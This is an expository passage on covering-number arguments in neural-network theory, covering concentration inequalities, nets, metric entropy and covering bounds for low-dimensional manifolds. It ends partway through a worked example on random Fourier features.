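# Covering-Number Arguments for Uniform Guarantees over Low-Dimensional Data Manifolds in Neural-Network Theory

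## From a guarantee for one input to a guarantee for every input

A covering argument is a proof method in probability and learning theory that extends a high-probability guarantee for one fixed input to a guarantee that holds, with nearly the same probability, for every input in an infinite set at once. The proof chooses a finite list of points such that every input is close to a listed point. It bounds the chance of failure at the listed points, then shows that little can change between an input and its nearest listed point. Neural-network theorists apply the method mainly to networks with random weights, as at the start of training. The inputs often lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface inside a space with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the length of the list then depends on the dimension of the surface.

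### One input

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and an input $x$ with $D$ coordinates. Neuron $i$ has a weight vector $w_i$, whose entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. It computes the cosine of the inner product $w_i \cdot x$, and the network outputs the average

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(w_i \cdot x).$$

The cosine keeps the arithmetic short because its values stay between −1 and 1, but most networks in use have other activation functions, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, used the cosine in random features, which they proposed as a way to approximate a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, with less computation. For inputs $x$ and $y$, $f(x-y)$ is a random estimate of the Gaussian kernel.

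Averaged over all draws of the weights, $f(x)$ equals $e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$. A single draw gives a slightly different number, and a concentration inequality, which bounds the probability that a random quantity strays far from its expected value, limits the difference. The one that fits here is Hoeffding's inequality of 1963. If $X_1, \dots, X_m$ are independent and each $X_i$ always lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$, then for every $t > 0$

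$$P\left(\left|\sum_i (X_i - \mathbb{E}X_i)\right| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i (b_i-a_i)^2}\right).$$

Each term in the network lies between −1 and 1, so the chance that $f(x)$ differs from its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. With 10,000 neurons and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is about 7 in a million. It does not depend on the number of input coordinates $D$.

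The exponential comes from applying Markov's inequality to $e^{sS}$, as *High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2026) does for a weighted sum $S = \sum_i a_i X_i$ of independent random signs $X_i = \pm 1$. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a non-negative random quantity reaches a given level by its expected value divided by that level. For any $s > 0$, this gives $P(S \ge t) \le e^{-st}\,\mathbb{E}e^{sS}$. Because the signs are independent, the expectation is a product of factors $\cosh(s a_i)$, each at most $e^{s^2 a_i^2/2}$. Choosing $s = t/\sum_i a_i^2$ then gives the bound $\exp(-t^2/(2\sum_i a_i^2))$.

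For a fair coin tossed $m$ times, Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, bounds the probability of at least three quarters heads by $4/m$, while Hoeffding's inequality bounds it by $e^{-m/8}$. For a thousand tosses, the two bounds are 0.004 and less than $10^{-54}$. A covering argument depends on this difference because it multiplies the failure probability at one point by the number of points in the cover.

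### Infinitely many inputs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a *pointwise guarantee*: someone picks the input, then the weights come out at random, and the output is probably close to its expected value. For a set $M$ of inputs and a failure probability $\delta$,

$$\text{for every } x \in M: \quad P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x)| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A *uniform guarantee* moves the words "for every" inside the probability:

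$$P\big(\text{for every } x \in M: \; |f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x)| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A guarantee can hold with high probability at each fixed input and still fail somewhere for every draw of the weights. Suppose the input is a single number that can be anywhere on the real line. By Dirichlet's theorem on simultaneous approximation, for any weights there are inputs far from zero at which every product $w_i x$ is close to a whole multiple of $2\pi$. At such an input all the cosines are close to 1, so $f(x)$ is close to 1, while its expected value $e^{-x^2/2}$ is practically zero. Every draw therefore has an error of almost 1 somewhere, although the chance of an error above 0.05 at any input chosen in advance is 7 in a million. The inputs with large errors differ from draw to draw.

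For finitely many inputs, the *union bound* extends a guarantee for one input to all of them, a step Vershynin calls "unfixing" the point. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. In a random graph, for instance, the chance that a given vertex's degree differs from the average by more than 10 per cent falls exponentially as the average degree grows. An average degree of a large enough constant times $\log n$ therefore keeps all $n$ degrees within 10 per cent of the average with high probability.

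For the cosine network, the sum of the failure probabilities reaches 1 after about 134,000 inputs, and a probability bound of 1 is uninformative. An interval contains infinitely many inputs, so the union bound fails there however wide the network is. The union bound can handle infinitely many events only when their probabilities shrink fast enough for the sum to converge. The proof in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025), for example, needs an estimate at every one of the scales 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but the available bound on the failure probability tends to 1 as the scale shrinks. At small scales the proof uses a deterministic estimate instead.

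### A finite net

The solution is to test only some inputs. A *net* of radius $r$ for a set $M$ is a finite set of points of $M$ such that every point of $M$ lies within distance $r$ of one of them. The smallest possible number of points in such a net is the *covering number* $N(M, r)$. For example, the 200 evenly spaced points $0.025, 0.075, 0.125, \ldots, 9.975$ form a net of radius $r = 0.025$ for the interval from 0 to 10, since no number in the interval is more than 0.025 from one of them.

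The error $f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x)$ between the marks depends on how fast it can change. Its *Lipschitz constant* $\Lambda$ is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, so moving a distance $r$ changes the error by at most $\Lambda r$. In the cosine network with one input coordinate, the slope of $f$ is at most the average of the $|w_i|$, about 0.8, and the slope of $e^{-x^2/2}$ never exceeds 0.61. So $\Lambda = 2$ is a safe choice unless the weights are unusually large, which has negligible probability.

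With 10,000 neurons, the probability that the error reaches 0.05 at one or more of the 200 marks is at most 200 times 7.5 in a million, or 0.0015. Between marks the error can grow by at most $2 \times 0.025 = 0.05$, so it is below 0.1 on the whole interval with probability above 99.8 per cent. An interval ten times as long needs 2,000 marks, and about 1,850 extra neurons bring the failure probability back to 0.0015. The required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of marks. The argument fails on the whole real line, which has no finite net, and Dirichlet's theorem shows that bad inputs do exist there. A later section extends the argument to random features in any dimension, where it must also handle the randomness of $\Lambda$.

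Some authors let the points of a net lie outside $M$, which changes the count by no more than halving the radius would. A net is usually called an "epsilon-net", but computational geometers use that term for a set that contains a point from every sufficiently large range in a given family.

The logarithm of the covering number is called *metric entropy*. In base 2, it is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a point of the set to within $r$. Kolmogorov defined it in 1956 under the influence of information theory. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, he wanted it for a question close to Hilbert's 13th problem, whether compositions of functions of fewer variables can represent every function of three or more variables. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov developed the theory at length in *$\varepsilon$-entropy and $\varepsilon$-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959).

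### Data on a manifold

The number of points in a net grows at least exponentially with dimension. If a net for one side of a square needs 200 points, a net for the whole square needs on the order of $200^2$, and each further dimension multiplies the count again. A cube in 784 dimensions needs more than $200^{784}$ points. Taking the logarithm makes this number much smaller, but the width that the argument requires still grows at least in proportion to the number of coordinates.

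Real inputs rarely fill such a cube. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. Rotating the picture through a full turn moves this point along a closed curve. The curve bends through all 784 dimensions, but the angle alone fixes the position on it. If the picture can also shift sideways and up and down, three numbers describe every image in the resulting set.

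A *manifold* $M$ of intrinsic dimension $d$ is a smooth curved set that looks like ordinary $d$-dimensional space close up. The dimension $D$ of the surrounding space is its ambient dimension. For example, the rotations of an image form a curve, and the 360 images at whole degrees form a net for it. If the resolution rises from 784 pixels to a million, 360 images still form a net of roughly the same radius, once each image's vector of brightness values is rescaled to a fixed length. The next section explains how the covering number depends on $d$ and on the shape of $M$.

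In *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem*, Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright (2020) use rotated and shifted images to motivate their model of classification. In the model, each of two classes is a manifold, and a network must learn to tell them apart. For these images, the manifold's dimension is the number of independent transformations, which is typically small. When engineers add rotated and shifted copies to a training set, the data around each original image are low-dimensional by construction. For photographs in general, low dimensionality is an empirical hypothesis.

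Smoothness is a stronger assumption than low dimension. Buchanan and colleagues concede that the manifolds images trace out under such transformations lack a differentiable structure. This happens because images have sharp edges. In an idealised image with unlimited resolution, a shift by a small distance $h$ changes the brightness on a strip of width $h$ along each edge, which moves the image by a distance proportional to $\sqrt{h}$. For small $h$, $\sqrt{h}$ is much larger than $h$, so the path has no well-defined speed.

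### Every input and the average input

A uniform guarantee is much stronger than a low average error on test data, which is how practitioners usually judge a network. Suppose a classifier recognises a rotated digit at every angle except those within one particular one-degree range. If all angles are equally likely, its test error is 1/360, or about 0.3 per cent. If a scanner tilts every page by an angle in that range, the error is 100 per cent. A guarantee that holds at every point of $M$ rules out such failures, so it bounds the error for any test distribution on $M$, including one chosen after inspecting the weights.

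A pointwise guarantee is enough to bound the expected share of failing inputs. If each input fails with probability at most $\delta$ over the draw of the weights, then the expected share is also at most $\delta$ under any test distribution fixed before the draw. A covering argument becomes necessary when the inputs may depend on the weights, or when a later step of the proof uses a bound for the worst input.

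Analyzing training requires a guarantee for every input. When a network learns by gradient descent in small steps, each step changes its output at $x$ according to an average of the current errors at the training inputs $x'$, weighted by the neural tangent kernel. This kernel is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at $x$ and $x'$. To track the error over a whole manifold, Buchanan and colleagues need the kernel to be close to a known limit at all pairs of points at once, whereas earlier work dealt with pairs fixed in advance.

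The conclusion about the trained network is also uniform, because the network classifies every point of both manifolds correctly and so has zero error for every test distribution on them. The theorem covers only one-dimensional manifolds and networks whose width grows as the 99th power of their depth, up to logarithms. It also relies on a technical condition that the paper verifies only for pairs of coaxial circles.

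### Covering inputs and covering functions

So far the net has consisted of inputs, and the randomness has come from the weights. The survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020) credits Rahimi and Recht with the first uniform guarantee of this type for random features. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (Sutherland and Schneider, 2015) tightened that guarantee using the same method, which places a net over the differences between inputs, applies Hoeffding's inequality at the net's points, and uses a Lipschitz bound between them.

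*Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features* (2026) applies their version to show that the square of the largest kernel error, over all pairs of inputs in a bounded region, shrinks at least as fast as $\log(m)/m$ for $m$ random features. For a single pair fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives $1/m$, so in this case the uniform guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

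Many papers on neural networks use the same terms for a different construction, in which the net consists of functions and the randomness comes from the training samples. For a network fixed in advance, the average loss on $n$ samples concentrates around the expected loss, again by a Hoeffding-type inequality. But training selects the network after the samples are known, so the bound has to hold for every network that training might return.

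*Approximation and Generalization Abilities of Score-based Neural Network Generative Models* (2025) therefore places a net over a class of networks. Two networks count as close if their outputs differ little at every input and time step. A union bound over the net then compares true and measured loss for all networks in the class.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, cover the space of weights instead. With $p$ parameters, their net has at most $(1 + C/\varepsilon)^p$ points, where $C$ depends on the range of the weights and the network's sensitivity to them, so the metric entropy is proportional to $p$. They compare this with the exponent of a concentration bound, which is proportional to $nD/\Lambda^2$ for $n$ samples with $D$ coordinates and networks with Lipschitz constant at most $\Lambda$. The comparison shows that, with high probability, a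 network whose training error on noisy labels is below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{nD/p}$, up to logarithmic factors.

That count of weights does not depend on the intrinsic dimension $d$ of the data. A paper that assumes data on a manifold can still have a covering number that grows with the size of the network if it covers a set of functions. The size of a cover of the inputs depends on $d$ instead of the number of parameters.

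## How many balls it takes to cover a manifold

A uniform guarantee is harder to obtain when the net has more points, so a proof needs an upper bound on the covering number $N(M, r)$. Comparing volumes gives such a bound without constructing the net, because non-overlapping pieces of $M$ cannot have a larger total volume than $M$. Volume here means $d$-dimensional volume, which is length for a curve and area for a surface.

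### From separated points to a net

We choose points of $M$ one at a time, each more than $r$ away from all the earlier ones, until no such point remains. The process ends because $M$ is closed and bounded. Every point of $M$ then lies within $r$ of a chosen point, since otherwise we could still add it. The chosen points therefore form a net of radius $r$.

A set of points that are all more than $r$ apart is a *packing*, and the packing number $P(M, r)$ is the size of the largest one. A largest packing is a net, so $N(M, r) \le P(M, r)$. A ball of radius $r$ cannot hold two points more than $2r$ apart, so a net of radius $r$ also has at least as many points as any packing at distance $2r$:

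$$P(M, 2r) \le N(M, r) \le P(M, r).$$

Packings are easier to count than nets. Draw a ball of radius $r/2$ around each point of a packing. No two of these balls overlap, because a shared point would put their centres at most $r$ apart. Each ball contains a piece of $M$, and the volumes of the pieces add up to at most the volume of $M$. The lecture notes Iwen and Bates (2014), in *Intro to CS and Big Data*, compress the argument into one chain of inequalities, which in the present notation is

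$$N(M, r) \le P(M, r) \le \frac{\mathrm{vol}(M)}{\min_{p}\, \mathrm{vol}\big(M \cap B(p, r/2)\big)},$$

where $B(p, r/2)$ is the ball of radius $r/2$ around a point $p$ of $M$. What remains is to show that none of the pieces is too small.

### The volume of a curved piece

If $M$ were flat, each piece would be a $d$-dimensional ball of volume $\omega_d (r/2)^d$, where $\omega_d$ is the volume of the $d$-dimensional unit ball. If $M$ is curved, a piece can have less volume. For example, a straight line through the center of a ball of radius 0.05 has length 0.1 inside the ball, while a closed loop of length 0.06 has at most 0.06.

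The *reach* of $M$, written $\tau$, rules out such cases. It is the largest distance from $M$ within which every point of the surrounding space has a unique nearest point on $M$. A circle or sphere has a reach equal to its radius, since its centre is equally far from all its points. A flat plane has infinite reach. A V-shaped curve has reach zero, because points midway between the arms have a nearest point on each arm, however close they are to the corner. The reach is also small when $M$ nearly touches itself. For example, two straight parallel strands 0.02 apart have a reach of 0.01.

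*Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples* (Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger, 2004) uses the reach to bound the volume of a piece of a manifold from below. Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger wanted to know how many random samples are enough to reveal the manifold's topology, such as its number of connected components and holes.

Their proof takes the part of $M$ within distance $s$ of a point $p$ and projects it onto the tangent plane at $p$, the flat $d$-dimensional space that touches $M$ there. Projection cannot increase volume, so the volume of the projection is a lower bound for the volume of the piece. A point of $M$ at distance $s$ from $p$ is at most $s^2/(2\tau)$ from the tangent plane. By Pythagoras, its projection is at least $s\cos\theta$ from $p$, where $\sin\theta = s/(2\tau)$. The projection of the piece therefore contains a flat ball of radius $s\cos\theta$,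 so the piece has volume at least $\omega_d (s\cos\theta)^d$.

Setting $s = r/2$ and dividing volumes gives the covering lemma:

$$N(M, r) \le \frac{\mathrm{vol}(M)}{\omega_d\,(r/2)^d\,(\cos\theta)^d}, \qquad \sin\theta = \frac{r}{4\tau}, \qquad r < \tau.$$

The condition $r < \tau$ keeps the projection well behaved and the curvature factor close to 1. Even at $r = \tau$, $\cos\theta$ is 0.968, so curvature raises the bound by about 3 per cent per dimension, or less than a factor of two for $d = 20$. Without such a condition, the formula can be false. For a circle of radius 0.01 and $r = 0.1$, it gives an upper bound of 0.63 balls, but covering the circle takes at least one.

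Papers on random projections restate the lemma in several forms. Iwen and Maggioni (2012), in *Approximation of Points on Low-Dimensional Manifolds via Random Linear Projections*, keep the condition $r < \tau$ and absorb both $\omega_d$ and the curvature factor into one constant:

$$N(M, r) < \frac{\mathrm{vol}(M)\,(d/2+1)^{d/2+1}}{2^{d/2}\, r^d}.$$

Eftekhari and Wakin (2013), in *New Analysis of Manifold Embeddings and Signal Recovery from Compressive Measurements*, report that after careful study they could not confirm some of Niyogi and colleagues' proofs. They published their own versions of several of the results, with slightly different statements.

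A later proof takes another route and does not depend on the disputed ones. Iwen, Schmidt and Tavakoli (2022), in *On Fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss Embeddings of Compact Submanifolds of $\mathbb{R}^N$ with Boundary*, start from the fact that a manifold of reach $\tau$ has intrinsic curvature of at most $1/\tau^2$, the curvature of a sphere of radius $\tau$. Günther's volume comparison theorem then implies that a small ball inside $M$ has at least the volume of a ball of the same radius inside that sphere. The result is

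$$N(M, r) \le \frac{\mathrm{vol}(M)}{\omega_d\,(r/2)^d\,\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{24\tau^2}\right)^{d-1}}, \qquad r < 2\sqrt{6}\,\tau .$$

The curvature factor weakens the bound slightly more here than in the older lemma, by about 4 per cent per dimension at $r = \tau$, but it holds for radii almost five times as large.

Both bounds assume that $M$ has no boundary. A ball centered on a boundary may contain only half as much of $M$ as usual, or less. Iwen and colleagues therefore cover the boundary first, as a manifold of dimension $d-1$, and then the interior. The boundary adds a term of order $r^{-(d-1)}$, which matters less as $r$ shrinks. For a curve with two ends, the bound is the length divided by $r$, plus 2. For the interval from 0 to 10 at $r = 0.025$, this gives 402, although 200 balls are enough.

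A matching lower bound shows that the rate $r^{-d}$ is not an artefact of the method. Iwen, Schmidt and Tavakoli (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Low-Distortion Embedding Dimension of Submanifolds of $\mathbb{R}^n$*, bound the volume of a piece from above. For $r \le \tau/2$ they obtain

$$N(M, r) \ge \frac{\mathrm{vol}(M)}{\omega_d\,(8r)^d}.$$

The reach limits both how tightly a manifold bends and how close together its strands run. Only tight bending can make the piece of the manifold inside a ball too small, so only bending can invalidate the upper bound on the covering number. Strands that run close together let one ball cover several of them at once, which lowers the covering number and can invalidate the lower bound.

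### The circle and the solid ball

The covering number of the unit circle can be computed exactly. A ball of radius 0.1 around a point of the circle covers an arc of length $4\arcsin(0.05) \approx 0.2001$. The circumference $2\pi$ contains 31.4 such arcs, so a net needs 32 points. The volume bound gives $2\pi/0.1 \approx 62.8$, so it guarantees only that 62 points are enough.

| Radius $r$ | Lower bound | Exact covering number | Volume bound |
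|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 32 | 62 |
| 0.01 | 308 | 315 | 628 |

The lower bounds in the table come from a sharper form of the 2021 inequality, before its authors simplified the constant to 8.

The volume bound for the circle is too large by a factor of two, almost entirely because it uses a packing as a net. A packing at distance 0.1 can have 62 points, with neighbouring points just over 0.1 apart, while the best net has 32 points almost 0.2 apart. In $d$ dimensions, using a packing as a net increases the count by a factor of at most about $2^d$ when $r$ is small. This adds at most about $0.69\,d$ to the metric entropy, which is usually less than the main term $d\log(1/r)$.

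Covering a solid ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions with balls of radius 0.1 requires at least $10^{1000}$ of them, because each has $0.1^{1000}$ times the volume of the solid ball. A unit circle in the same 1,000-dimensional space still needs 32.

In the cosine network of the previous section, with an error of 0.05 at the net's points, each unit of metric entropy requires 800 neurons. The circle has a metric entropy of about 3.5, so it needs about 2,800 neurons. The solid ball has a metric entropy of at least 2,303, so it needs more than 1.8 million.

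### What the constant hides

For $r < \tau$, taking the logarithm of the covering lemma gives

$$\log N(M, r) \le d\log\frac{1}{r} + \log \mathrm{vol}(M) + \log\frac{1}{\omega_d} + d\log 2.07 .$$

Authors often quote only the first term. The others can be larger.

The volume $\omega_d$ of the unit ball is 4.2 for $d = 3$, 0.026 for $d = 20$ and about $2 \times 10^{-40}$ for $d = 100$, and $\log(1/\omega_d)$ grows like $\tfrac{d}{2}\log d$. On the unit sphere, the surface volume also shrinks with $d$ and cancels this growth, so Iwen and colleagues can bound the number of balls by $3.4\sqrt{d}\,(2.1/r)^d$ for $r < 1$. The usual textbook bound for the sphere is $(3/r)^d$. Bounds specific to the sphere are of order $d^{1.5}\log d\,/\,r^d$, with no further factor exponential in $d$, but they do not carry over to general manifolds.

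On other manifolds, there is no such cancellation. For example, if a mechanism has $d$ joints that turn independently, and each joint angle traces a unit circle in its own two coordinates, the resulting torus has reach 1, like the unit sphere, but its volume is $(2\pi)^d$. For $d = 20$, the covering lemma's bound on the number of balls is about $3 \times 10^{16}$ times as large for the torus as for the unit sphere of the same dimension. Part of the difference comes from size, since the torus lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{20}$. The corresponding bounds on metric entropy differ by about 38, or slightly less than 2 per dimension.

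Volume that grows exponentially with the ambient dimension $D$ is more damaging. The $2^D$ corners of the cube with side $2/\sqrt{D}$ all lie on the unit sphere. A path along the cube's edges can visit every corner exactly once, in an order called a Gray code. Slightly rounding the turns makes this path a smooth curve with $d = 1$.

For $D = 1000$ and $r = 0.1$, two corners in the same covering ball differ in at most 10 coordinates, so one ball covers fewer than $10^{24}$ of the roughly $10^{301}$ corners. Covering this one-dimensional curve, which passes through every corner, therefore takes more than $10^{277}$ balls. Its metric entropy is proportional to $D$, as it is for the solid ball.

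The reach of this curve is of order $1/\sqrt{D}$. A larger reach would limit the length only weakly. If a closed curve in the unit ball has reach $\tau$, the tube of radius $\tau$ around it cannot overlap itself and must fit inside a ball of radius $1 + \tau$. For $\tau = 0.1$, this gives an upper bound on the length that grows roughly like $11^D$. A theorem whose width or sample size depends only on $d$ must therefore assume, explicitly or implicitly, that the logarithm of the volume does not grow with $D$.

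A small reach also forces proofs to use finer nets than their accuracy requires. If a radius of 0.1 would be accurate enough but the reach is 0.001, the proof has to shrink $r$ below 0.001 to apply the covering lemma, which adds $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ per dimension to the metric entropy. The reach also limits how small the volume can be. Iwen and colleagues show that a manifold without boundary has at least the volume of a $d$-dimensional sphere whose radius is the reach $\tau$.

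### Dimension without smoothness

Some of the sets that motivate the theory have zero reach, so the covering lemma does not apply to them. For example, when an idealised sharp-edged image is shifted by $h$, its distance from the original is proportional to $\sqrt{h}$, so the path of its shifts has infinite length and zero reach. The balls can still be counted directly. Two shifts that differ by $r^2$ give images about $r$ apart, so a net of radius $r$ needs on the order of $1/r^2$ images.

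The *Minkowski dimension* turns this count into a definition. It is the exponent $d$ for which $N(M, r)$ grows like $(1/r)^d$ as $r$ shrinks, or more exactly

$$d = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log N(M, r)}{\log(1/r)},$$

when the limit exists. For a smooth, bounded manifold it equals the ordinary dimension, because the upper and lower volume bounds both have the rate $r^{-d}$. The path of the shifted image has Minkowski dimension 2, although a single number describes every image on it. If the image can also shift up and down, two numbers describe the set and its Minkowski dimension is 4.

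The exponent need not be a whole number. The Cantor set is what remains of the unit interval after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining part, and so on. After $k$ steps, $2^k$ intervals of length $3^{-k}$ remain, so the set's dimension is $\log 2/\log 3 \approx 0.63$.

A covering argument uses only the number of balls, so a theorem can assume $N(M, r) \le (C/r)^d$ directly, without mentioning smoothness. Theorists of diffusion models do this with a closely related condition.

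The *doubling dimension* replaces the limit with a rule that has to hold at every radius and every place. It is the smallest $k$ such that, for every $R$, $2^k$ balls of radius $R/2$ centred on $M$ can cover the part of $M$ inside any ball of radius $R$ centred on $M$. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a covering bound. If $M$ has diameter $\Delta$, one ball of radius $\Delta$ covers it, $2^k$ balls of radius $\Delta/2$ cover it, and after about $\log_2(\Delta/r)$ halvings

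$$N(M, r) \le \left(\frac{2\Delta}{r}\right)^k .$$

The diameter is the only constant in this bound, which does not involve volume or reach. However, the bound assumes low doubling dimension, which is a stronger condition than low Minkowski dimension. For example, the 1,000 unit vectors along the axes of a 1,000-dimensional space have Minkowski dimension zero because they form a finite set. Any two of them are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so a ball of radius $\sqrt{2}$ around any one covers the whole set, but a ball of half that radius covers only the point at its center. Covering the set therefore takes 1,000 of the smaller balls, and the doubling dimension is about 10, the base-2 logarithm of 1,000.

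### Several manifolds at once

Data with several classes may lie on several manifolds, perhaps of different dimensions. Putting their nets together gives a net for the union, so the counts add:

$$N(M_1 \cup \dots \cup M_n, r) \le N(M_1, r) + \dots + N(M_n, r).$$

A union of manifolds need not have positive reach. Two crossing lines, for example, have reach zero at the crossing, but each line can be covered by its own net.

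The piece with the largest dimension dominates the sum when the radius is small enough, but that radius may be very small. For example, a curve of length 1,000 needs about $500/r$ balls, and a flat patch of area 1 needs about $0.4/r^2$. At $r = 0.01$ the curve needs 50,000 balls and the patch only 4,000. The patch needs more balls than the curve only when $r$ is below about 0.0008.

If all $n$ pieces have similar covering numbers, taking their union adds only $\log n$ to the metric entropy. Iwen and Roach (2022), in *On Outer Bi-Lipschitz Extensions of Linear Johnson-Lindenstrauss Embeddings of Low-Dimensional Submanifolds*, find the same pattern with Gaussian width, another measure of size. The squared Gaussian width of the set of directions between points in a union of $n$ flat $d$-dimensional pieces is at most a constant times $d + \log n$.

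The covering number can depend on the ambient dimension $D$ through the number of pieces $n$. Signal processing often assumes *sparse* vectors, which have at most $s$ non-zero coordinates out of $D$. They form a union of $n = \binom{D}{s}$ flat pieces, one for each choice of positions. For $D = 1000$ and $s = 10$, $\log n$ is about 54, while the main term within one piece, $s\log(1/r)$, is only 23 at $r = 0.1$. The total still grows only logarithmically with $D$, so sparse vectors need far fewer balls to cover than the full space.

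### Dimension depends on the radius

A flat ribbon of length 10 and width 0.01, with rounded ends, can be covered by about 50 balls of radius $r = 0.1$ in a row, since each ball spans the ribbon's full width. Halving the radius doubles the count, as it does for a curve. At $r = 0.0001$ the balls are much smaller than the width, and the ribbon needs about 4 million. Halving the radius now quadruples the count, as it does for a surface. The ribbon's Minkowski dimension is 2 because it depends only on the limit as $r$ tends to zero, but at any radius well above 0.01 the count scales as it does for a curve.

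The bound for manifolds with boundary has a term for each regime. At $r = 0.04$, its area term is about 80 and its boundary term is 1,000, while the true count is about 126. The boundary is mostly two long edges, so its term is proportional to $1/r$, like the one-dimensional count, but is eight times too large. A proof that used only the area term would give too few balls to cover the ribbon.

Pixels produce the opposite change, making the path of shifted images behave like a two-dimensional set at large radii and a one-dimensional set at small radii. Suppose each pixel records the average brightness over its area, and the distance between two images is the root-mean-square difference in brightness. For an image of unit size with edges of total length about 1, a shift $h$ larger than a pixel moves the image by about $\sqrt{h}$. When the shift is smaller than a pixel, the brightness of the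 edge pixels changes in proportion to $h$, and the path is an ordinary curve. The transition occurs at a radius of about 0.19 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels and about 0.03 for an image of a million pixels, so adding pixels extends the two-dimensional range to smaller radii.

Noise in all $D$ coordinates thickens a manifold much as width thickens a curve, so the estimated dimension of real data also depends on the radius used to estimate it. The relevant dimension for a covering argument with a single net is the one at the net's radius.

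## The basic argument, worked through for random features

The covering lemma gives a number of points for a given radius. We still have to choose the radius, and the right choice depends on how quickly the random error can change from one input to the next.

### Five steps

Let $E(x)$ be the error of a random network with $m$ units at the input $x$, for instance the difference between its output and its expected output. Suppose a concentration inequality gives $P(|E(x)| \ge t) \le 2e^{-mt^2/2}$ at every fixed $x$, $M$ satisfies $N(M, r) \le (C/r)^d$ for some constant $C$, and $E$ has Lipschitz constant at most $\Lambda$. We can then prove that $|E(x)| < \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in $M$ as follows.

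1. Fix one input and allow it half the error. The chance that $|E(x)|$ reaches $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$.
2. Place a net of radius $r$ on $M$. It has at most $(C/r)^d$ points.
3. Add up the failure probabilities over the net. The chance that the error reaches $\varepsilon/2$ at any of its points is at most $2(C/r)^d e^{-m\varepsilon^2/8}$.
4. Carry the bound to the points between. Every $x$ in $M$ lies within $r$ of some net point $p$, so $|E(x)| \le |E(p)| + \Lambda r$.
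5. Choose $r = \varepsilon/(2\Lambda)$, so that the gaps use up the other half of the error.

With this radius the net has at most $(2C\Lambda/\varepsilon)^d$ points. Setting the failure probability in step 3 equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m \ge \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d\log\frac{2C\Lambda}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

If $\Lambda$ is random, as it usually is, the chance that it exceeds the assumed value adds to $\delta$.

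Step 4 compares $E(x)$ with $E(p)$ along the straight line between the two points. This line usually leaves $M$, so the slope bound must also hold off the manifold. In *Optimal Rates for Random Fourier Features*, Sriperumbudur and Szabó (2015) write out the same steps for the derivatives of a kernel, taking the largest slope over the convex hull, which contains all these lines.

The required width grows linearly in $d$ but only logarithmically in $\Lambda$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a net of $N$ points requires $800 \log N$ units, as in the previous section. Each additional dimension multiplies $N$ by $2C\Lambda/\varepsilon$, so it adds the same number of units however many dimensions there already are. Doubling $\Lambda$ halves the radius and multiplies $N$ by $2^d$, which adds about $555\,d$ units whether $\Lambda$ rises from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

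A crude estimate of the slope is therefore good enough for most purposes. Even if $\Lambda$ doubles with each of $L$ layers, the extra width is only about $555\,dL$. The accuracy affects the width much more. Halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples the width, because $\varepsilon^2$ appears in the exponent of the concentration inequality.

### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features are the cosine network of the first section applied to pairs of inputs. They represent an input $x$ by the $2m$ numbers $\cos(w_i \cdot x)$ and $\sin(w_i \cdot x)$, each divided by $\sqrt{m}$. Because $\cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b = \cos(a-b)$, the inner product of two such representations is

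$$\hat{k}(x, y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \cos\big(w_i \cdot (x-y)\big).$$

Its expected value is the Gaussian kernel of unit bandwidth, $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2}$. By Bochner's theorem, any other continuous positive-definite kernel that depends only on $x - y$ and equals 1 at zero is also the average of such cosines under some distribution of the weights.

A linear model trained on the $2m$ numbers can then replace a kernel method, which would have to compare every pair of training inputs. *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* describes this model as a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed. Here, a "feature" means one weight vector with its cosine and sine. Some authors count the two coordinates separately, which doubles their feature counts.

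As an example, take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so that $D = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$. Suppose the images of interest form a manifold $M$ of dimension $d = 10$ with $N(M, r) \le (3/r)^{10}$, a bound that the 10-dimensional unit sphere satisfies. Suppose also that the brightness values are rescaled so that distances between images are of order 1; otherwise two typical images would be hundreds of units apart and the kernel would be practically zero. The goal is an error below $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for every pair of images in $M$, with failure probability $\delta = 0.01$.

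For one pair fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of an error of 0.05 or more by $2e^{-m(0.05)^2/2}$. This is below 0.01 when $m \ge 800 \log 200$, or 4,239 features. (If the pair could use the whole error of 0.1, 1,060 would do.)

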